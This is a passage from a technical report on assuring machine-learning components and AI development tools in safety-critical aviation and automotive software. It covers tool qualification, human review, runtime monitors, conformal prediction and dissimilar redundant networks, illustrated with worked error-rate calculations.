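The variation in a language model's output comes partly from its settings. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program running it usually draws one at random. If the team fixes the model version and the random seed, which determines the sequence of draws, it should get the same text from the same prompt each time. Small rounding differences can remain on parallel processors, though suitable hardware and software settings can remove most of them.

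A team that does all this has a repeatable tool, but the tool also repeats its mistakes, as a deterministic converter with a bug would. If it misses the 8.5 m requirement once, it will miss it in every run. Repeatability ensures that the team is using the tool it tested, but doesn't show whether the tool handles a requirement that the tests left out.

Fixing the seed can discard useful information. Suppose a set of requirements has 50 defects, and a model always finds 40 of them and finds each of the other ten half the time. A run finds 45 on average. If the team runs the model three times with different seeds and combines the findings, only 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 defects remain undetected on average. With one fixed seed, about five remain however often the team runs it. If another model always finds the same 45 defects, extra runs find nothing new. Both models have a detection rate of 90 per cent,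 so the team has to compare runs with different seeds to find out which kind it has.

### Human approval, existing rules or a measured error rate

Charrier, of the software company Wind River, wants a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. The ELISA Project's summary of the June 2026 workshop adds that engineers should not claim certification credit for AI output until then. The workshop was small, with in-person places limited to 35 (ELISA Project, *ELISA Workshop London 2026*, 2026). Its participants were not rejecting the technology. An Nvidia engineer described using AI to sort millions of reported MISRA rule violations in the Linux kernel and pick out those that carry real risk.

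Seres reaches a similar position on space software. He calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" (large language models) and treats them as unqualified tools. The project then has to record which artefacts came from a model and whether a person has reviewed each one, and declare the use of the model in its software product assurance plan. Seres works for Astra Labs, a company that offers software for this kind of process, so this is one vendor's view, not a space agency's position. The record-keeping is still sensible, because without it a reviewer may assume that a colleague wrote and understood a test that nobody has read.

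Oscar Slotosch argues in *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design* that engineers can assess an AI development agent under the existing tool-confidence clause of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Slotosch co-founded Validas, which helps companies classify and qualify their tools. In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (2025), he goes further and outlines a toolchain in which AI tools design, code, test and review car software, conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage validate the results, and only a few human interventions remain.

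Slotosch calls the idea primarily theoretical. The classification itself works, since the tool-confidence clause doesn't depend on how a tool works inside. The claim of a high chance of detecting errors is weaker. Static analysis finds a division by zero but not an 8.5 that should be 85, and a test that cannot fail still counts toward coverage. With so few people involved, the AI review tool would have to catch such errors, and that tool is itself classified as TCL3 unless something else checks it.

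*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes a more cautious use of a language model to help check data for the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds. Engineers write the rules for the data in B, a formal mathematical language. The language model would plan the checks and explain the results, a solver would determine whether the data satisfy the rules, and an engineer would confirm the outcome. A log would record each of the model's proposals with the solver's result.

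How the proposal was produced matters little, as with proofs that a small program can check. But the solver can only apply the rules it has, so it will miss an error that no rule covers or that a wrong rule permits. In this project a language model also helped to draft the catalogue of 147 rules, so the check depends heavily on human review of those rules. The paper lists two further risks, changes in the model's capability and prompt injection, in which text from a user contains instructions that divert the model.

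Another option is statistical qualification, in which the applicant measures how often the tool is wrong and the authority accepts a stated error rate. Charrier asks whether anyone can estimate a tool's false positives and false negatives. A team can do so for a fixed version and a well-defined task by running the tool on documents with known defects and counting its errors. A tool that finds 270 of 300 independent defects has a true detection rate between about 86 and 93 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1 per cent of defects, the team must test it on 299 independent defects without a miss.

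The committee behind DO-330 wanted tools to be at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. Human reviewers miss defects too, so a tool that detects 90 per cent of them might be acceptable. A fair test would give the tool and the reviewers it is meant to replace the same documents, with known defects that resemble those in the project's real documents. The result would hold only for that kind of document. Seres proposes something similar, with separate models that the team trains and verifies for each use.

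Statistical qualification is the most promising route for tools that review requirements, because it does not need a complete definition of a good review. It is much less promising for tools that write DAL A code nobody checks, for the same reason that testing alone cannot show that an ML component meets the strictest targets.

### The draft ISO/IEC annex

Appendix C of the draft ISO/IEC specification 22440 is about AI tools, according to ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling*. Part 1 covers the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. It also covers AI inside a safety function and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe.

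ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. Engineers are meant to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product, so Appendix C would not by itself change DO-330. An aviation authority would have to accept the appendix first.

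TR 5469 gives some idea of how these tools might be classified. As Validas describes it, usage level B1 is for AI that makes automated decisions in development and so affects code or tests that enter the product. Level B2, one step less critical, is for AI that only assists engineers. A tool whose code goes into the product unchecked would be B1, and one that suggests improvements to requirements would be B2.

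The distinction depends on what engineers do with the suggestions. If an engineer approves a document because a review tool lists no defects, the tool's output has in effect determined the decision, even though the procedure calls the tool an assistant. A useful annex would need to classify that case by the engineer's reliance on the tool, as ISO 26262 already does through the TD rating.

Aviation has less guidance. Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025) point out in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework* that EASA's 2023 AI roadmap did not yet mention guidelines for using AI in certification-compliant development. EASA's 2026 conference paper gives a principle, but no method for showing that a language model has reached a given level. ARP6983/ED-324, planned for the end of 2026, mainly covers trained models on board aircraft.

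### Measured error rates

Few studies measure language models on safety-critical documents, and the best numbers come from neighbouring fields. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined long coding sessions in which two AI agents, Claude and Codex, wrote an entire codebase. It split each response into components, such as a checkable fact or a diagnosis of a bug, and scored them separately. At least one component was inaccurate in 23.0 per cent of Claude's responses and 21.6 per cent of Codex's, and about 8 per cent of all responses had two or more inaccurate components.

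The agents did worst at explaining how something works and at diagnosing the cause of a fault, with error rates of about 10 per cent per component. Reviews consist largely of such judgements, so using agents for them calls for caution. The codebase was ordinary software, so rates on an avionics project could be higher or lower.

The study also offers some evidence about language models as judges. An AI scored the responses, and people who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of checkable facts, 96.6 per cent of diagnoses and 93.3 per cent of proposed fixes. This agreement is good for estimating an average but would be poor for accepting individual test results, because even 1.8 per cent disagreement means 180 doubtful verdicts in 10,000 tests.

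*EstRTL* (2026) tested four general-purpose models on 156 design tasks each, in code that describes digital circuits. On average, 49 per cent of the errors were obvious mistakes that a human hardware engineer would be very unlikely to make, and the most common errors affected only one or two lines. The models included DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so the number of errors has probably fallen.

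Errors of this kind are easy to see when reading every line, but easier to miss for a reviewer who has learned from years of colleagues' work where mistakes usually occur and skims the rest.

The weight-editing agent that Li and colleagues tested on vision models sometimes reported no faults when there were some. For a verification tool, this mistake is more dangerous than a false alarm.

None of these numbers would support a qualification in aviation. Stoppa and colleagues note that aviation language models have no dedicated open-source evaluation metrics, so people assess them with general-purpose knowledge tests. They consider serious use in aircraft development or certification unlikely until such metrics exist. A high score on a general test is little evidence that a model can detect a missing decimal place in a braking requirement.

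### How much a human reviewer adds

Most of these proposals depend on a person who checks the tool's output. How much that person adds depends on whether they catch the errors that the tool missed. Write D for the number of defects, t for the share that the tool misses, and h for the share of those missed defects that the reviewer also misses. If the reviewer accepts all the tool's correct findings, the number left is

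D · t · h

The table applies this to a document with 50 defects and a tool that finds 90 per cent of them. A reviewer working alone is assumed to miss 20 per cent.

| Who reviews the document | Defects left |
|---|---|
| The reviewer alone | 10 |
| The tool alone | 5 |
| Both, and the reviewer misses 20% of what the tool missed | 1 |
| Both, and the reviewer misses half of what the tool missed | 2.5 |
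| Both, but the reviewer reads only the tool's findings | 5 |
| As in the row above, and the reviewer also dismisses one correct finding in ten | 9.5 |

An applicant who multiplies the two miss rates, 10 and 20 per cent, would expect one defect to remain. That calculation assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent of the tool's, which they probably aren't, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. For example, an assumption that the document never states is difficult for both a person and a language model to spot. The tool is still worth having, because 2.5 remaining defects is much better than the reviewer would achieve alone, but the applicant would have understated the remaining defects by more than half.

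Reviewers may also stop looking carefully once a tool has checked the document, an effect psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports this effect in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the task less well than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Reviewing a requirements document is slower and less hectic than flying, so the effect may differ in size, but reviewers face the same temptation to trust a clean report.

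Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, discuss over-reliance on language models in safety-critical engineering and the opposite problem of engineers rejecting useful output without good reason. EASA warns more generally that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and asks that the human have a clear, workable role and suitable training. A signature on each AI-generated test shows that someone was responsible for it, but not that they worked out the expected result.

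A speaker at the ELISA workshop used an AI search tool while preparing slides and ended up with a fabricated cost comparison, which he told the audience to disregard. Another participant pointed out that a tool can now quickly produce a plausible safety manual of 20 to 30 pages that does not cover the right assumptions.

Nicola Di Miscio of Nvidia recommended tuning AI reviewers to miss as little as possible, on the principle "better an annoying alert than an invisible defect", which is right up to a point, but false alarms make the engineer's job harder. If the tool reports 45 real defects among 450 findings, the engineer has to reject nine out of every ten, and will sooner or later reject a real one. As the last row of the table shows, dismissing a tenth of the correct findings leaves 4.5 real defects in place, and the team is hardly better off than with no tool.

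Reviewers can stay more independent by reading the document and writing down their own findings before opening the tool's report. This takes as long as an ordinary review, so the tool improves quality but saves no time. Teams that want to save time have to measure h. They can plant defects that the tool is known to miss and count how many the reviewers find with the tool's report in front of them. If the reviewers find 15 of 30, h lies between about one third and two thirds, and a document like the one in the table would still contain between 1.7 and 3.3 of its 50 defects.

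## Detecting wrong outputs during operation

A sign reader that passed all its tests will still miss some signs, so a separate function has to detect its errors during operation. This function, called a runtime monitor, checks the inputs or outputs of an ML component and rejects those it classifies as unsafe. Because nobody knows the right answer for a new image in flight, the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a reading outside the permitted conditions or an output that contradicts another instrument. Space engineers use the same idea. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which supports the European space standards, gives guidelines for running models inside a "safety cage", for all software except the most critical category.

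### Monitoring the operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measurable conditions with the domain's limits. For the sign reader, it could take ground speed from the navigation system, the light level from a sensor and visibility from the airport's weather service. It rejects the network's output as soon as any value leaves its range. People write its rules, so engineers can trace and test the monitor like any other program.

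However, a monitor can check a condition only if a sensor measures it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on a runway detector whose ODD requires clear daylight. The data recorded the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather. The monitor could therefore check only six numbers, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees, and could not have detected fog.

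An ODD monitor also misses every error that occurs within the permitted conditions. For example, if the network fails to detect a sign at 40 m in clear air, all the values the monitor checks are still in range.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 786,432 numbers, and Cima and colleagues point out that many statistical methods work poorly with so many. Detectors therefore usually reduce the image to fewer numbers before comparing it with the training data.

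The simplest kind of monitor uses image statistics. Dario and colleagues compute four statistics for every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fit a curve to the values of each statistic and cut off the extremes, for example at 1 per cent. In operation, the monitor computes the same statistics and rejects the image if any is out of range.

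An extreme value shows that an image is unusual, but an image with four ordinary values may still be unlike the training images. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part. A picture of a traffic cone can have ordinary brightness and edges. They also warn about correcting images first, because brightening a dark image moves its brightness into the permitted range without restoring detail that the camera failed to record.

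Other detectors use the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output. One method stores the activations from training images, measures how far a new image's activations are from the fifth-nearest stored example, and rejects the image if the distance is large.

Dario and colleagues use ranges instead of distances. They run the network on the training images, keep the last layer's activations for correct detections only, and sort them into groups. The smallest and largest values of each activation in a group define a box. Suppose there are only two activations, and in one group the first ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from 0 to 1. A new detection with values 4 and 0.5 falls inside this box and passes. A detection with values 4 and 3 falls outside, and the monitor rejects it unless another box contains it.

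A box monitor can flag an error on an ordinary-looking image, which a monitor based on image statistics cannot do. But it misses the error if the network computes much the same activations for a traffic cone as for a helicopter, because the detection then falls inside the box. It also can't help when the network overlooks a sign completely, because there is no detection to check.

### Uncertainty estimates

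Most detectors attach a confidence score to each output, and a monitor can reject outputs with low scores. However, the scores are often too high or too low given the real uncertainty. A more careful approach is to train the network to predict the size of its own error.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, do this for the corners of a runway. For each corner, their network outputs a position and a standard deviation σ. For a single coordinate with error e, the usual loss is

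loss = e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 4 pixels, the loss is 8 if the network predicted σ = 1, 1.9 if it predicted σ = 4, and 3.0 if it predicted σ = 20. Training therefore penalises both underestimating and overestimating the uncertainty. In operation, the monitor rejects an output whose σ is too large for the aircraft's purpose.

The estimates are calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as the predicted σ implies. Calibration alone does not make them useful, because a network that gives the same average σ for every image can be calibrated overall. The monitor cannot use such a σ to distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

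The network learns σ from the training data, just as it learns the positions, so both can be wrong at once on unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues warn that the model may then give badly wrong outputs with high confidence. Uncertainty estimates work best on difficult images of a familiar kind, such as those of a distant runway.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's output so that the result contains the right answer with a chosen probability. It works with any trained model and needs only a set of labelled calibration examples not used for training.

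Suppose a detector draws a box around a runway, and the next program needs the whole runway inside the box. Consider just the left edge. Engineers choose the share of failures α that they will accept, say 10 per cent, and then take three steps:

1. They run the detector on n calibration images and compute a score for each, which is larger the worse the output. Here the score is the number of pixels by which the box cuts off the runway's left side, and it is negative if the box leaves space there.
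2. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. In operation, the software moves the left edge of every box outwards by q pixels.

With 19 calibration images, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 11 pixels, every left edge moves 11 pixels outwards. The guarantee is

P(true edge lies inside the enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α

The proof adds the unknown score of the new image to the 19 known ones. If every order of the 20 scores is equally likely, the new score has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case it is no larger than q. This holds regardless of the detector's quality, although a bad detector gets a large margin.

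The argument depends on the calibration and operational examples being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same operating conditions are exchangeable. The condition fails when a system is calibrated on summer images and then operated in winter, or calibrated on hundreds of frames from nine flights and then operated on a tenth.

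A small α requires many calibration images, because k cannot exceed n. For α = 10⁻⁵, a team needs at least 99,999. The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true coverage of a margin computed from one set can be higher or lower. With 1,000 images and α at 10 per cent, it will usually lie between 88 and 92 per cent.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to two runway detectors on LARD, a public set of landing images. They divided α = 30 per cent equally among the four edges, 7.5 per cent each. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of cases, above the guaranteed 70. The division is cautious because when one edge is wrong, others in the same image often are too. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side.

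These detectors scored at least 96 per cent on a standard accuracy measure. On a stricter measure that also requires the box to contain the whole runway, they scored about 1 per cent before the enlargement and 53 to 57 per cent after it. A landing system would need a much smaller α and therefore larger boxes. The margins are calculated from pairs of predicted and true boxes, so they cannot correct for a runway that the detector did not detect.

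The guarantee is an average over inputs and does not hold for each one. Suppose that 2 per cent of images show fog, and that the enlarged box contains the true edge in 91.5 per cent of clear images but only 17 per cent of foggy ones. The overall coverage is

0.98 × 91.5% + 0.02 × 17% = 90.0%

and the promise of 90 per cent holds, although the boxes are nearly useless in fog. The team can calibrate separately on foggy images and get a guarantee for fog. That is still an average, over thin and dense fog and over near and distant runways. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every single image.

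Conformal prediction needs another step before it can serve as a monitor. A margin of 11 pixels that is the same for every image cannot warn of a bad one. For a sign classifier, the method produces a set of possible signs, and a monitor could reject every image whose set contains more than one. But the guarantee would not apply to the accepted images alone. With coverage of 90 per cent, about 100 sets in 1,000 may lack the right sign. If the monitor accepts 600 of the 1,000 images, all 100 errors could be among them, giving an error rate of 17 per cent.

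### Checking outputs against geometry and other sensors

Satellite navigation receivers have long used spare measurements to find faulty ones, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway images. The real positions of the runway's corners are known from surveys, so the corners in the image have to fit together. The check has four steps:

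1. The network predicts where each corner is in the image and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best explain these predictions.
3. The program calculates where the corners would appear from that position.
4. It divides each difference from the network's prediction by the predicted σ, squares the results and adds them up. A large total means that the predictions contradict one another.

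The solver uses the eight coordinates of the four corners to find six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the network is working normally and its errors follow a bell curve, the total exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.2 rejects 1 per cent of good outputs.

This check finds a single misplaced corner, but not errors that fit the geometry. If the network shifts all four corners sideways by the same amount, the solver can fit the shift almost perfectly with a slightly different heading. The same happens if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, show that such faults are harder to detect and distort the position estimate more. Taking the orientation from another instrument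 helps because it leaves only three unknowns and five spare numbers.

Bruvik and colleagues also calculate a protection level, which is a bound on the size of an undetected error. An undetected error may exceed this bound only with a small, specified probability, called the integrity risk. The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate. If the alert limit is 10 m, the crew can use the system while the protection level is 7 m but must switch to other instruments when it rises to 13 m.

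The protection level would be infinite without restrictions on the possible faults, so engineers have to list the faults they consider and give each a probability. Satellite operators can base these probabilities on years of fault records. For a neural network, the probability of a misplaced corner comes from its measured error rate, so the calculation can be no more reliable than the tests described earlier. The list also has to include cases where fog or a dirty lens displaces several corners at once. So far, Bruvik and colleagues have demonstrated the method on an illustrative runway example.

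Few of these checks would detect a sign that the network missed, but a comparison with an airport map could. If the map shows a sign 50 m ahead and the network detects none, the monitor raises an alarm. This requires an up-to-date map and an accurate position. The monitor could also compare successive images, since a sign should not vanish and reappear. This catches isolated errors but not those that persist for the whole approach.

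### Safety against availability

A monitor that rejected everything would let no error through, so its detection rate means little without its rate of false rejections. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of wrong outputs that the monitor catches and f the share of good outputs that it rejects. Then

undetected errors = e · (1 − d)
rejected outputs = e · d + (1 − e) · f

Suppose 1 per cent of a component's outputs are wrong (e), and its monitor rejects 95 per cent of the wrong outputs (d) and 2 per cent of the good ones (f). Of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are wrong. The monitor catches 950 and misses 50, so 0.05 per cent of all outputs are undetected errors. It also rejects 1,980 of the 99,000 good outputs. In total it rejects 2,930 outputs, or 2.9 per cent, and only about a third of those rejected are wrong.

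The proportion of rejections that are justified falls as the model improves. If the model's error rate drops to 0.1 per cent and the monitor stays the same, fewer than one rejection in 20 is justified.

Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so engineers can trade one kind of mistake for the other. The table assumes that the scores of good and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the example above:

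| Wrong outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Undetected errors | All rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 0.01% | 9.4% |
| 99.9% | 27% | 0.001% | 28% |

The tolerable rate of false rejections depends on the system. In Pai's braking system, the network may miss up to 12.4 per cent of images. If the network misses 10 per cent and a monitor rejects 2 per cent of the good detections, 11.8 per cent of images yield no usable detection, which is just within the limit. If the monitor rejects 5 per cent of the good detections, the total rises to 14.5 per cent, and the system would miss more signs than the safety target allows.

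### How monitors have performed in tests

The 95 per cent in this example is optimistic. Dario and colleagues trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic LARD images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector failed their strict accuracy standard on 20.2 per cent of the images. They added three monitors: an ODD monitor, the one based on image statistics and the box monitor. These reduced undetected errors to 10.5 per cent of all images, but also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 per cent.

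The monitors did not do much better than chance. They rejected 40.8 per cent of the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors, whereas rejecting the same number at random would have caught 40.8 per cent. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The box monitor alone reduced it to 18.1 per cent and rejected only about a tenth of the images. The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images outside the ODD even when the detector is right. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

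They also altered the test images artificially. The table converts their results for medium severity into the detection and false rejection rates used above:

| Test images | Detector wrong | Image statistics: errors caught / good outputs rejected | Box monitor: errors caught / good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
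| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 37% |

The monitor based on image statistics flagged every defocused image but missed most images with frosted blur, although both kinds of blur roughly doubled the detector's error rate. An applicant who had tested the monitor only on defocused images would have reported a detection rate of 100 per cent. In every row, this monitor rejected good outputs about as often as bad ones. It detects unusual images, which are a poor sign of wrong outputs. The box monitor did worst on random noise, where it rejected good outputs six times as often as wrong ones.

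Research on pedestrian detection supports the same conclusion. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a detector had missed a person. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the results do not come from driving. The monitor compares the detector's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. With the monitor's threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

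Three out-of-distribution detectors reached only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent on the same photographs. Another measure is how often a monitor gives a random image with a missed person a worse score than a random image with no missed person. The best of the three detectors achieved 54.3 per cent and the trained monitor 92.9 per cent, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to flag unfamiliar images, and the mistakes they had to catch here were mostly on familiar kinds.

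On unfamiliar kinds of images, the trained monitor lost most of its advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold and tested the monitor on six other collections, including sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. On average, the share of people found rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. In bad weather, the case most relevant to cars, it rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. In their conclusion, they claim 85 per cent for new kinds of images also, which contradicts their own results. One out-of-distribution detector did best on sketches and another on handmade objects, while the trained monitor did best on the other four collections.

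*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a monitor made of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. The paper likewise weighs the safety gained against the availability lost, and assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on work from 2021 to 2024, recommends further research on real-time monitoring, and these results support that advice.

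### The generalisation error of a learned monitor

A monitor that learns from data can fail on unseen inputs for the same reasons as the model it monitors. A second monitor watching the first would have the same problem. Cima and colleagues conclude that an out-of-distribution detector needs much the same statistical analysis as the main function. They add that once a monitor becomes complex enough, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the model instead.

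The runway study contains a likely example of such a failure. If the range for each of the four image statistics excludes 1 per cent of training images at each end, the four ranges together should reject at most 8 per cent of similar images. On the new runways, the monitor rejected 18 per cent of the images that had already passed the ODD monitor. The ranges apparently fitted the 22 training runways better than the 79 new ones.

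The usual reply is that the monitor's task is easier, because it only has to accept or reject each output and can be set to reject doubtful ones. It also doesn't have to be nearly perfect, because catching 95 per cent of errors cuts undetected errors to a twentieth.

This reply holds when checking an answer takes less knowledge than finding it. Comparing four corners with the known shape of a runway is far simpler than finding the corners in an image. The check uses the network's own uncertainty estimates but contains no trained model. Comparing ground speed with a limit, or a detected sign with a map, is similarly simple and needs no trained model. Engineers can write such checks as ordinary programs and verify them under DO-178C, so the regress ends with these checks.

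It fails when the monitor has to solve the original problem again. To detect from the image alone that the network missed a sign, a monitor has to detect the sign itself. The monitor of Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, learned from tens of thousands of labelled photographs and relies on a vision network with 86 million weights, so it is hardly a simpler component. Its gain also shrank from 20 percentage points to five when the kind of image changed.

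A learned monitor can still be worth having, provided the team measures its detection rate. Only the model's wrong outputs count towards that measurement. By the 3/m rule, the team can claim that the monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors if it catches all of about 60 independent errors. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent produces about 60 errors in 6,000 independent test images. To claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent, the team needs about 300 errors, and therefore about 30,000 images.

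The errors used to test a monitor have to come from the model's real operating conditions, in their usual proportions, and a better model takes longer to produce them. Blurring the images or adding noise would produce errors faster, but the result would mostly depend on which alterations the team chose. The image-statistics monitor caught between 16 and 100 per cent of errors, depending on the kind of alteration.

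## Limiting the effect of wrong outputs through redundancy and fallback

After a monitor rejects an output, the system can stop producing output and leave the task to the pilot, or it can switch to another function that engineers trust more.

One long-established design runs two channels that perform the same function separately and compares their results. In dissimilar redundancy, engineers build the channels differently so that one mistake is unlikely to affect both. Dmitriev and colleagues used this approach to take their runway sign classifier from DAL D to DAL C.

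### Two networks and a comparison

The classifier sends every camera image to two networks. YOLOv2 finds and classifies signs in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes areas that might contain a sign and then examines each one. The requirements call for differences in almost everything else as well:

| What differs | Shared mistake it should prevent | What the channels still have in common |
|---|---|---|
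| Network design | A weakness peculiar to one design | Both learn to find signs from labelled images |
| Training software (MATLAB, PyTorch) and programming language | A bug in one framework | The definition of a correct detection |
| Simulated images (FlightGear, X-Plane) | Wrong labels or unrealistic scenery from one simulator | The list of airports, weather and distances to cover |
| Developers and testers | One person's misunderstanding | The requirements they all read |
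| Computer hardware | A fault in one type of processor | The camera and its image processing |

The difference in hardware is still only a requirement, because the team tested the trained models without installing them on aircraft computers.

In their DAL D study, Dmitriev and colleagues required the system to recognise signs less than 75 m away, and they kept that requirement for DAL C. But the shared list of conditions in the data requirements covers only images taken from 10 to 16 m. If the developers collected only those images, both networks could miss the same distant signs, even if their designs were very different.

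A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two results. If both networks report the same class of sign and their boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.32, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The IoU is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

An IoU of 0.32 is a loose match. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 15 high, with one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 300 pixels and cover 900 in total, so their IoU is 0.33 and the monitor accepts them. An offset of that size hardly matters for reading a sign aloud, but it would matter on a pilotless aircraft that uses the sign's position to steer.

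Requiring agreement also protects against false signs better than against missed ones. Suppose that each network misses 1 per cent of signs and reports a non-existent sign in 0.1 per cent of images, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for reporting a sign | Signs not reported | Images with a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both networks must find it | 1.99% | 0.0001% at most |
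| Either network is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Under the agreement rule, the system fails to report nearly twice as many signs as a single network. In almost all of these cases only one network missed the sign, so the monitor can mark the output as invalid and the crew knows not to rely on it. In the other 0.01 per cent, both networks report nothing and the monitor has no disagreement to detect. A braking system whose main hazard is a missed "do not enter" sign might do better with the either-network rule, if the crew can tolerate more false alarms.

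### A threshold chosen for availability

Dmitriev and colleagues wanted the system to be available more than 95 per cent of the time. They chose 0.32 by measuring the overlaps on test images and fitting them with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1.

They report a mean overlap of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66, the standard deviation cannot exceed

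√(0.66 × 0.34) ≈ 0.47

and reaches that value only if every overlap is exactly 0 or 1. The paper also gives the parameters of the fitted curve, 5.88 and 3.01, which imply a standard deviation of 0.15. The 0.54 is therefore probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the threshold.

According to the fitted curve, about 1.8 per cent of overlaps fall below the threshold of 0.32, so the overlap check alone leaves the system available 98 per cent of the time. A threshold of about 0.39 would still have kept availability above 95 per cent. The paper does not explain the choice of 0.32, but the team may have been allowing for the availability lost when the networks disagree about an image's class.

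More seriously, availability measures only how often the monitor blocks the output. Choosing a threshold for safety would require testing the monitor on images that at least one network gets wrong and counting how many of those errors it lets through. Dmitriev and colleagues do not publish this count.

The overlaps also come only from FlightGear images, the kind YOLOv2 was trained on. Faster R-CNN was trained on X-Plane images, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of simulator. Neither network was trained on real photographs, and the overlaps on those could be quite different.

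### What the second network replaces

Dmitriev and colleagues count five of their 23 DAL C objectives as justified by the architecture, but their objective-by-objective table supports only four:

- identifying derived requirements, which arise during design and do not come from a higher-level requirement
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
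- covering every statement of the code with tests

The fifth objective concerns data and control coupling, or how parts of a program exchange data and call one another. According to the table, conventional methods can satisfy this objective. The study leaves it out of scope, but an applicant would still have to satisfy it.

The four objectives help engineers find unintended behaviour. The second network instead limits the harm from any that remains, provided the two networks do not share it. This is a reasonable trade for a DAL C system with a pilot on board, but the safety case then depends mainly on the claim that the networks are independent.

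The same claim supports the lower assurance level. In an earlier paper, the same group argues that two dissimilar networks can each be at DAL D while the whole system meets DAL C. EASA's 2024 guidance does not let applicants lower the level of an item inside an ML component, so an applicant in Europe would first have to persuade EASA that the two networks are separate components.

### When both channels fail together

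A failure of several channels at once for the same reason is a common-cause failure. Let p be the chance that one network is wrong, and β the share of its errors that have a cause common to both. The chance that both are wrong is then

P(both wrong) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide. If each network is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, the result is:

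| Share of errors with a common cause | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 |
| 50% | Once in 2,000 |

With a tenth of the errors shared, the pair fails together about 100 times as often as it would if the networks were independent. If each network makes a tenth as many errors while β stays at 10 per cent, joint errors become only ten times rarer, rather than the hundred times rarer they would be under independence.

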